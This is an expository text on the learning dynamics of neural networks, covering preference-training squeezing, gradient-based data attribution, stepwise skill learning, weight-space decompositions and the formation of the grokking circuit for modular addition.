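A language model outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the first-order rule to this setting. In the simplest case, where the model predicts one token y for an input x, a step on the example (x′, y′) gives

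Δ log π(y | x) ≈ −η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′, y′)

where π is the model's probability. The three factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on x′. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere.
- K is the neural tangent kernel. It is now a matrix, with an entry for every pair of tokens, and it converts the error on x′ into changes in the logits on x.
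- A converts those into changes in log-probability, by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities.

The formula for a full response adds up the effects of its individual tokens. Each prediction also depends on the response so far, so K compares whole prompts and responses. The formula can therefore be used to study how learning one answer to a question affects the probability of a different answer.

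Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's relative influence on other examples is fairly stable, so K itself can change during training. To test this, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and computed the kernel for 200 images after each pass through the data. Its size changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others was fairly stable after the early passes. For instance, training on a 4 consistently had a strong effect on the predictions for 9s, which look similar. Computing the full kernel for a language model required too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound based on observed changes in probability, which is weaker evidence.

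For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For 500 of the prompts, they also prepared other responses, such as paraphrases, answers to unrelated questions and scrambled words, and measured the probability of each one every 25 updates.

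In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains only on the preferred answers, and their probability rose throughout. The probabilities of paraphrases and rejected answers rose at first and then fell, although the model never trained on them. The decomposition explains both changes. When K is large, training on the preferred answer also raises the probability of similar responses. But G shrinks as the model learns, and probabilities must sum to one, so eventually the other responses become less likely as the preferred answer becomes more likely. The probability of scrambled words, which have little in common with normal text, fell from the beginning.

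Preferred answers to other training questions also became more likely, even when paired with the wrong prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this contributes to hallucination, where the model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. Their measurements fit this idea, but the researchers recorded the probabilities of prepared responses and did not trace particular hallucinations in the model's output.

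### Why preference training can lower both answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both a preferred and a rejected answer, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It uses a copy of the model from before DPO as a reference. Several groups have found that both answers unexpectedly become less likely, with the probability of the rejected one falling faster.

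In the decomposition, DPO has two error terms, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer. Each is the predicted probabilities minus the answer's tokens, all multiplied by β(1 − a), and the rejected answer's term enters with the opposite sign. The coefficient β is fixed, while a lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the model separates the two answers better than the reference model does, so the updates weaken once the model has learned a pair.

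The surprising behaviour comes from the term for the rejected answer. Gradient ascent on a rejected token's loss lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these other tokens gets the largest increase, and after the softmax it can gain probability while all the others lose it.

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the result of one large training step to lower the probability of C, and of an equally large step to lower the probability of A instead.

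| Token | Before | After a step against C | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The step against C also cuts the probability of B by more than half. Most of the probability A gains comes from B, because C had little to begin with. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The step against A has no such side effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that the probability of the rejected token always falls and that of the most likely remaining token always rises. The probabilities of the other tokens tend to fall when the distribution is sharply peaked and the rejected token was already unlikely.

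Preference datasets often produce these conditions. A person or another model usually wrote both answers, so neither is what the model itself would most likely say. The preferred answer is in the position of B, though DPO's other term pushes it up. At a token where both answers have the same context, the two terms partly cancel and the squeezing disappears. Once the answers diverge, their contexts differ and the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland leave a full analysis of this interaction to future work, so their proof covers only the downward term.

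Under DPO, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely, in some models after a brief rise in the preferred one. The model's most likely tokens became more likely. Their log-probability, measured at each position given the preferred answer up to that point and summed over the response, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers by less, from −130 to −90. Under DPO, the probability of both answers fell faster when the model had undergone more supervised fine-tuning beforehand, as the theory predicts for a more sharply peaked distribution.

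If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights on both answers, then running ordinary DPO. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on only the preferred answers, using about 1,000 test questions and two language models as judges. Before DPO, their version won 47% of comparisons according to both judges. After two passes of DPO, it won 65% according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% according to Claude 3 Haiku, though 52% is too close to 50% to count as a difference. After four passes, the figures were 69% and 60%. Probabilities for other responses also fell more slowly, as the theory predicted.

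Later work has refined the account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that process images and text, and attributes squeezing to rejected answers that are too easy. For these answers, the factor 1 − a often doesn't weaken the update enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly along directions of high curvature, and reduces it with an optimiser that penalises curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model trains on its own responses. The paper also defines a score for each token that can identify harmful updates before they happen.

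### From one training step to data attribution

The same rule can trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a test example and g′ the gradient on a training example. A step on the training example changes the test loss by about −η g · g′, where g · g′ is the neural tangent kernel multiplied by the errors on both examples. In the linear model above, if the second input's error is also −1, the step on the first input lowers the second input's loss by about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the second input's error is +1, its loss rises by about the same amount.

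TracIn, one of the most widely used attribution methods, adds up these effects over training. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of η g · g′ over a set of checkpoints, with the learning rate η and the gradients g and g′ taken at each one. It estimates how much an example contributed during the actual training run.

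The choice of checkpoints matters because influence changes during training. In Saxe and colleagues' deep linear network, for example, each mode follows an S-shaped curve, and almost all the influence occurs between the slow growth at the start and the slow growth at the end. TracIn would miss this influence if no checkpoint came from that period. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) derives how influence changes over time in such a network and connects this to the gradual learning of hierarchical structure.

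Influence functions start from a different counterfactual: how would the trained model differ if the example had been missing? Suppose training reaches a minimum of the average loss over n examples. Removing one of them moves the minimum slightly, and to first order the test loss changes by

(1/n) gᵀ H⁻¹ g′

where H is the Hessian of the training loss, its matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each direction's contribution by its curvature. For example, suppose both gradients are (1, 1), and the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The plain inner product gives each direction a weight of 1, but the corrected one gives them weights of 0.1 and 10. Where the curvature is high, the other examples hold the weights in place, and removing one makes little difference.

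TracIn and influence functions can give different results when a dataset contains the same example twice and the model ends up fitting it exactly. TracIn attributes roughly half of the fall in the example's loss to each copy. The influence function, which uses gradients at the end of training, correctly gives zero, because retraining without one copy would leave the final prediction unchanged. Both results are right, since TracIn measures how much the training steps on each copy reduced the loss, while the influence function estimates how the final prediction would change if one copy were removed.

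Influence functions correspond less closely to retraining in neural networks. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, there are many minima, and some directions have zero or negative curvature, so H⁻¹ may not exist. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The result estimates how the final parameters would shift if an example counted less in the loss and the model were kept close to its current state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the proximal Bregman response. It can differ from the effect of retraining from scratch, especially with a new random seed. Biderman and colleagues group TRAK, another attribution method, with methods that estimate the effect of retraining.

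The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the curvature matrix has about 1.8 × 10¹³ entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation feasible in three steps. First, it treats each layer separately. It then approximates the layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one describing correlations among the layer's inputs and the other correlations among the gradients at its outputs. Together these have about 8.4 million entries, and inverting each one is enough to invert the product. Finally, EK-FAC keeps the directions given by the two matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each direction from the gradients, which corrects part of the approximation error.

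Gradient Atoms uses these gradients to find directions that many examples share. Other studies use them to trace the growth of a circuit, rather than a prediction, back to the training data.

### Gradient similarity follows the answer format

Researchers often take a high attribution score as a sign that two examples involve the same knowledge or skill. This is hard to check with benchmarks because questions about similar content tend to have the same answer format. For example, many tests of factual knowledge are multiple choice. Kim and colleagues separated content from format by rewriting five benchmarks in seven answer formats each. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. The formats fell into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, a choice among four labelled options, and JSON, a structured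 data format.

This gave 35 datasets. For 64 examples from each, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer. They left out the weights that convert tokens to and from activations, so that shared vocabulary could not directly produce a match. They calculated the average cosine similarity between gradients from different datasets, corrected for noise within each dataset. A value of 1 would mean the two datasets' average gradients point in the same direction.

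Similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same class of format, but about 0.0 when the same benchmark was put in different classes, no higher than for pairs that shared neither benchmark nor class. This pattern held for models from four families with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early checkpoints of pretraining through to the final, post-trained models.

Format also affected the choices of LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning data by comparing its gradients with those of a target benchmark. LESS chose the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. For MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but their share rose only from 0.9% to about 3%. The share of long answers changed much more, falling from 68% to roughly 14%. For two other targets, examples in the benchmark's own format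 were 2.4 and 1.9 times as common in the selection as in the pool.

Ren and Sutherland had seen something similar in their fine-tuning experiments. Training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, no matter how different their meanings were. Paraphrases that kept an answer's format but changed its meaning also usually had higher probabilities than paraphrases that kept its meaning but changed its format.

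All of this is consistent with the first-order rule. Training a model to answer "B" makes it more likely to answer other questions with a single letter, which lowers the loss on multiple-choice tests. The inner product correctly measures that effect, but a lower loss does not have to come from shared content. Kim and colleagues accept that selecting data in the right format can improve benchmark scores, and dispute only the claim that such data must teach the relevant skill.

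These results cover short answers in fine-tuning and may not apply to attribution for pretraining documents, where earlier studies found more abstract connections between influential texts and a model's output. Content may also matter among examples in the same format, since the average gradients of two benchmarks with similar-looking answers have a similarity of 0.4, well below 1. Using gradient similarity as evidence of shared content would require comparing examples with the same answer format, or showing that the similarity persists when the format changes.

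## Splitting training into directions in weight space

The average loss of a language model usually falls smoothly, even if the model learns individual skills abruptly. Suppose a dataset contains 100 equally common kinds of example, and the loss on each kind is 1 until the network learns it and 0 afterwards. If the network learns one kind every 100 steps, the average loss drops by 0.01 each time, and a plot of it over 10,000 steps looks like a straight line.

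An average of smooth curves is also smooth, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence of hidden steps. To find out whether the curve hides steps, researchers have to split the loss by example, by direction in weight space, or by both at once.

### Skills as discrete units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that large models learn in this stepwise way. Under their quantization hypothesis, knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, or quanta, which a network has either learned or not. They also proposed that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which examples require them follow a power law.

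Let p_k be the fraction of examples that use the kth most common quantum, and suppose it is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that use it, a network that has learned the first n has a remaining excess loss proportional to

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ constant × n^(−α)

With α = 1, learning twice as many quanta roughly halves the excess loss. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, the excess loss falls as a power law in network size. So the hypothesis would explain both smooth scaling laws and the sudden appearance of particular abilities.

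Michaud and colleagues first tested the quantization hypothesis on data built to satisfy it. They made 500 tasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Extra input bits indicated which task to do, and some tasks were far more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common task to the least, while the average loss across tasks followed a smooth power law.

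"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" compared Pythia language models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, the paper calls a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on more than one.

They looked for the quanta themselves using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They computed the gradient of the loss on each token, then sorted the tokens into 400 clusters based on the angle between each pair of gradients. One cluster contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognisable reason. But the procedure puts each token in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only for monogenic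 tokens. Kim and colleagues found that gradients follow the format of an answer, which is another reason to doubt that every cluster is a skill.

Cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. Since Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, the agreement is weak evidence. They called universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledged that a smooth process might explain gradual scaling more simply.

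Larger experiments have since followed single tokens through training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a validation set to estimate when its main drop happened, how long it lasted and how large it was. The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late, and their times followed a power law. The researchers could reconstruct the slope of the average loss from these times and one common shape, across more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion training tokens. When they gave more weight to training examples whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen interval, the validation loss fell 11% faster. Because the fit finds only the main drop for each token, it does not show how many skills the model needs to predict that token.

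Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, show how the loss would fall on a token that needs two skills. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own calculation with one common to all of them. The loss on one task fell to about half a bit when the network learned the task's own calculation, paused there, and fell again when it learned the common one. In their account, the network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, so frequency alone no longer sets the order. Demand is the fraction of examples that need the quantum, and conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. For instance, a network that can square numbers should find x⁸ easier to learn.

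That may fix part of the original model, which treated quanta as independent. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the original model also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it can accurately predict how loss falls with network size.

### Dividing a change in loss among the weights

Splitting the loss by example cannot separate two skills that the same example needs. If the skills depend on movement in different parts of weight space, splitting the loss by direction might. Loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced, is the simplest way to do so. It assigns to each weight the product of its gradient and its movement:

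change in loss ≈ Σ (gradient for weight i) × (movement of weight i)

The two-weight network from earlier sections, with a = 2, b = 1 and a target of 6, has gradients of −4 for a and −8 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights increase by 0.04 and 0.08. Multiplying each gradient by its weight's change gives allocations of −0.16 and −0.64. These add up to −0.80, but the loss falls by 0.792 because the gradient changes during the step. Lan and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. The allocations become −0.162 and −0.630, and their sum matches the change in loss to three decimals.

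The gradients come from the whole training set, but the optimiser updates the weights using small batches. A weight can therefore move in a direction that raises the loss, which makes its allocation positive. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, only 50.7% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it in a typical step. Hardly any weight helped consistently, and on average a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps.

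Adding up the allocations by layer showed that, in ten runs of the same network, the first and last layers raised the loss over training while all the others lowered it. This pattern did not appear in the simpler networks. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer lagged slightly behind the rest in an oscillation, so they froze it at its random starting values, and the network reached a lower training loss. Freezing the first layer did not have this benefit, because the layers near it then lowered the loss less.

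For finding skills, however, individual weights are poor units, for the reasons the first section gave.

### Following each example along chosen directions

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends the idea to arbitrary directions in weight space and to single examples. Its method, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), has five steps.

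To choose the directions, the method starts at the first of a series of checkpoints and finds the direction in which the loss curves most, the top eigenvector of the Hessian. At each later checkpoint it does the same, after excluding the directions already found. The resulting directions are at right angles to one another, and each had high curvature at some point in training.

**Project the change in loss.** For an example x and a direction b, the first-order contribution of the movement from one checkpoint to the next is

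(gradient of the loss on x, along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the direction b for its high curvature, so the gradient along it may change a lot during the movement. To correct for this, they add half the curvature times the square of the movement to the first-order term. With a gradient of −2, a movement of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the first-order term is −0.20 and the correction is +0.05, for a total of −0.15. Computing the curvature separately for every example would take too long, so they estimate it from the curvature for the whole dataset. They multiply that curvature by the ratio of the change in the example's gradient along b to the change in the dataset's gradient along b.

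For each example and direction, the running total over training is called the projected loss. An example that needs two skills has one loss curve but a projected loss curve for each direction, so the two skills may show up in different curves.

For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups examples whose projected losses change at similar times and sets aside those that fit no group. An example can therefore belong to different groups for different directions, which addresses the difficulty that Michaud and colleagues had with polygenic tokens.

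Before clustering, the researchers discard every direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they also drop the examples whose own projected loss rises. Both filters use the whole run, so POLCA in this form can only describe training after it ends.

### Finding the carried digit

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a task where they knew the skills in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits. Getting a digit right requires knowing which position it is in and whether to carry a 1 from the position to its right. They chose one new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50 directions. For a typical direction, the second filter removed nearly half of the output digits.

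Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the position of each digit, since the network learned the positions at visibly different times, but it did not recover carrying. The best cluster contained 51% carries, about the share expected by chance, because two random digits produce a carry roughly half the time. With POLCA, the best cluster contained 97% carries and included 74% of the carries that the algorithm had not set aside.

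They also counted the clusters whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The table gives both measures for several ways of splitting the loss. The carry figures leave out clusters made up mostly of carries into the thousands place, where carrying just means the first digit is 1.

| Curves | Directions | Most carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden abrupt change |
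|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | None | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation | 50 largest weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | Random | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | Hessian, checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA | Hessian, checkpoints in order | 97% | 36% |

The curvature correction contributed little. Without it the best cluster still contained 95% carries, and 31% of clusters had a hidden abrupt change.

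The natural-language experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens and 30 directions. Four directions failed the first filter, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster that a program could describe by a simple part-of-speech pattern. One cluster held the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. When one group's projected loss fell, the other's rose by a smaller amount. The plain loss curves of such clusters stayed smooth.

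This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic result, because nobody has a list of the skills in Wikipedia text to check the clusters against. The researchers also refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the center of each cluster. The arithmetic result shows that the method can recover a skill that isn't visible in the loss curves, but only in a small model with very frequent checkpoints. Larger models need much more compute for the Hessian calculation and much more storage for the checkpoints.

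### Directions that many documents share

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, March 2026) introduced a method for finding out what a fine-tuning dataset teaches without first choosing a behaviour to look for. The method starts from the training documents and does not need a series of checkpoints.

Rosser tested it on Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, and 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In this test, those matrices had 2.2 million weights. For each document, Rosser computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the added weights.

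Directions of high curvature dominate the raw gradients and would hide the rest. Rosser used EK-FAC, the curvature approximation from the previous section, and kept 50 directions in each of the 136 added matrices, 6,800 in total. Rosser then divided the gradient along each direction by the square root of its curvature. For example, a gradient of (10, 1) with curvatures of 100 and 1 becomes (1, 1). The inner product of two gradients corrected this way is nearly the quantity that influence functions use.

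A dictionary-learning algorithm then looked for 500 directions, the atoms, such that a few of them add up to approximately each document's gradient:

gradient of document i ≈ α_i1 d_1 + α_i2 d_2 + …

Here the d are the atoms, which all documents share, and most of the coefficients α are zero. A document that corrects grammar and answers in bullet points could have one atom for each behaviour, whereas the clustering by Michaud and colleagues would have put it in only one cluster. The result depends on how heavily the algorithm penalises non-zero coefficients. A typical atom appeared in about 2,500 documents with a penalty of 0.01, about 100 with 0.1, and none with 1.0.

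Rosser scored each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between the uncorrected gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. The score exceeded 0.5 for only 5 of the 500 atoms and 0.1 for only 43, so most of the dictionary was noise or a mixture of unrelated things. The five best atoms corresponded to short factual answers (with a score of 0.725), grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. These are types of task and answer rather than subjects, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings about gradients and format.

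An atom can be converted back into a change to the added weights. Rosser applied five atoms to the model in both directions and at five strengths, and asked 100 questions for each, about 60 of which invited the behaviour being tested. A simple text search counted how often the behaviour occurred. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over the ten settings.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unmodified model | Highest | Lowest |
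|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is far too large to be chance. It is also the best evidence that an atom can capture a change in the weights that controls a behaviour, because nobody had labelled any document as containing a list. The gains of 1 and 5 points mean little, since each is the best of ten attempts on 100 questions.

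Bulleted lists had by far the largest increase, despite having one of the lowest scores in the table for coherence, which measures how closely the documents' gradients agree. The effect of adding an atom also depends on how often the model already behaves that way, and Rosser suggests that this is why coherence failed to predict it. Numbered lists fit this explanation well, because the model already produced them for 58 questions and only about 60 were suited to them, so the number could fall much further than it could rise. Yes-or-no answers fit less well. They started at 39% and could have risen much further, but they gained only 12 points, and at high strengths the model's output stopped making sense. Apparently, even when many documents' gradients share a direction, moving the model far along it can damage the model. With only five atoms, it is hard to say more about how coherence relates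 to the size of the effect.

Rosser made these changes to a finished model and did not use the atoms to alter training. Because the gradients come from a single set of weights, the atoms don't show when the model learned each behaviour.

### Whether learning happens in a few directions

Both methods assume that a modest number of straight directions can capture what a network learns. POLCA also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning throughout training. One reason for confidence in these assumptions is an experiment in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). In a classifier with k classes, the loss usually curves much more steeply in about k directions than in all the others. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient's squared length lay in the space of those k directions, the top subspace. The fraction started small and soon rose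 close to 1. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, ten directions out of about 90,000 contained nearly the whole gradient. The top subspace also changed little after the first hundred steps or so, whereas the space of the next ten directions kept changing.

Even when the gradient lies almost entirely in the top subspace, training inside that subspace alone can fail to reduce the loss. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained three small networks, including a transformer, normally until the gradient lined up with the top subspace. From then on they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, which they recomputed at each step, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. They made the switch when the convolutional network's accuracy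 was about 53% and the transformer's about 69%, so both still had plenty of room to improve.

Their explanation uses a loss with two weights:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The valley is steep in x and nearly flat in y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), and more than 99% of its length is along x. Yet x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss of 0.175, and y for the other 0.125. Steps along x can remove the 0.05, but noise from the next small batch pushes the weights back up the side of the valley, so lasting progress comes from the small steps along y.

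An experiment by Song and colleagues supports this account. The gradient left the top subspace almost as soon as they switched from small batches to the full dataset, and returned when they switched back. At high learning rates, oscillation at the edge of stability also brought the gradient into the top subspace, even without batch noise.

Other researchers have since confirmed the main result. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training without the top subspace often matched or beat ordinary training, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) similarly reports that step size inside the top subspace mostly affects stability, while step size outside it mostly affects training speed. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the top subspace is more useful for explaining sharpness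 than for identifying which directions reduce the loss.

None of this rules out a small subspace of another kind. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies the matrix that relates small differences in a network's starting weights to the resulting differences in its final weights. Training worked when restricted to about 300 directions along which these differences shrink, or to about 1,000 along which they grow. It needed about 4,000 directions when restricted to those along which the differences stay nearly unchanged.

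AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, keep the Hessian eigenvectors but choose those that contain most of the current gradient, whatever their curvature. On four standard equations from physics, training in this subspace matched ordinary training, provided that they also searched for a good step size each time. They recommend keeping a fraction of the gradient very close to 1, so they discard very little, which makes the match less surprising. The selected directions also change from step to step, so one could not use them to follow a skill through training.

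Kangaslahti and colleagues knew of the problem with top directions, so their first filter discards any direction that only oscillates, since it produces no lasting fall in the loss. The filter is imperfect. In Song and colleagues' example, runs start at x = 1 and y = 1, where x accounts for 500 of the total loss of 500.5. That part of the loss soon disappears, so x passes the filter even though it only fluctuates for the rest of training. POLCA would still find y at the second checkpoint, because it excludes directions it has already used. But a network with 9 million weights has many flat directions, and 50 directions chosen for their curvature could miss much of the slow progress along them.

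The choice of directions matters more for some uses of the method than for others. Using random directions still produced a cluster with 90% carries, so the link between carrying and movement in weight space does not depend on the Hessian. However, the share of clusters with hidden abrupt changes fell from 36% with Hessian directions to 3% with random ones. The Hessian directions may isolate real events that a random direction blurs together, or some of the abruptness may come from how the researchers chose the directions. Shuffling the checkpoints made little difference to the count, so it at least does not depend on the order in which they collected the directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question. They note that a single Hessian eigenvector may combine several concepts, and that directions that are not at right angles might separate the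 concepts better, although their contributions would no longer add up.

A skill may not be learned at a single moment. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts of vocabulary, grammar and meaning through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They measured how strongly the loss depended on the part of the activations that represented each concept. This dependence generally first peaked at or before the point when the ease of reading the concept from the activations was increasing fastest. For some concepts, it then stayed high or rose again later in training, and a single date of learning would miss this later dependence.

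A network can also learn something it needs without lowering the loss at the time. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on algorithmic problems where the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute budgets and then dropped. Before the drop, the networks already represented intermediate steps of the calculation. Removing individual steps damaged performance, even though learning them had not by itself lowered the loss. A method that dates learning by drops in the loss would date these steps too late or miss them, so finding them requires looking at what the network computes.

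## How circuits form during training

A half-formed circuit is hard to recognise, so researchers usually start with the fully trained network. They work out which components carry out a task and how, then use this to define a metric they can compute at any checkpoint. One such metric is the network's loss when it can use only that circuit. Computing the metric at earlier checkpoints shows when the circuit formed. If the metric changes steadily before the change in behaviour becomes visible, it is called a progress measure. Researchers can then retrain the network while blocking or speeding up the circuit's formation, and check whether the behaviour changes too.

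### Grokking on modular addition

Some networks fit their training data early but do well on new data only much later, a delay known as grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum of two numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it climbed to nearly 100%.

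The finished network adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. It gives each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and it stores the angle as a sine and a cosine. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding, the network's first layer of weights, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for sin(w(a + b)).
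3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For the correct c, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because moving 8 places turns the angle by 112/113 of a full circle. The network adds the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

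Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's activity. The formula implies that the outputs depend on only ten directions among the 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each k. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss. Removing that activity and leaving the rest raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

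They compute two progress measures by splitting the network's outputs into waves across all values of a and b. For the restricted loss, they keep only the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and compute the loss from those. It falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. For the excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training data. A memorised table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing these few should affect it little. A rise in the excluded loss therefore means the network has come to depend on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised.

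| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network gradually replaces its memorised solution to the training examples with a circuit, but the ordinary loss curves don't show this change. The circuit is in place before test accuracy jumps. The jump comes during cleanup, when training removes what is left of the memorised solution, which had presumably been distorting the answers to new pairs.

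Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to drive both changes. It favours small weights, and the trigonometric circuit needs less total weight than the memorised table. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup. The networks took much longer to grok with weaker weight decay, and never did without any regularisation. With enough training data, test loss fell alongside training loss, with no delay.

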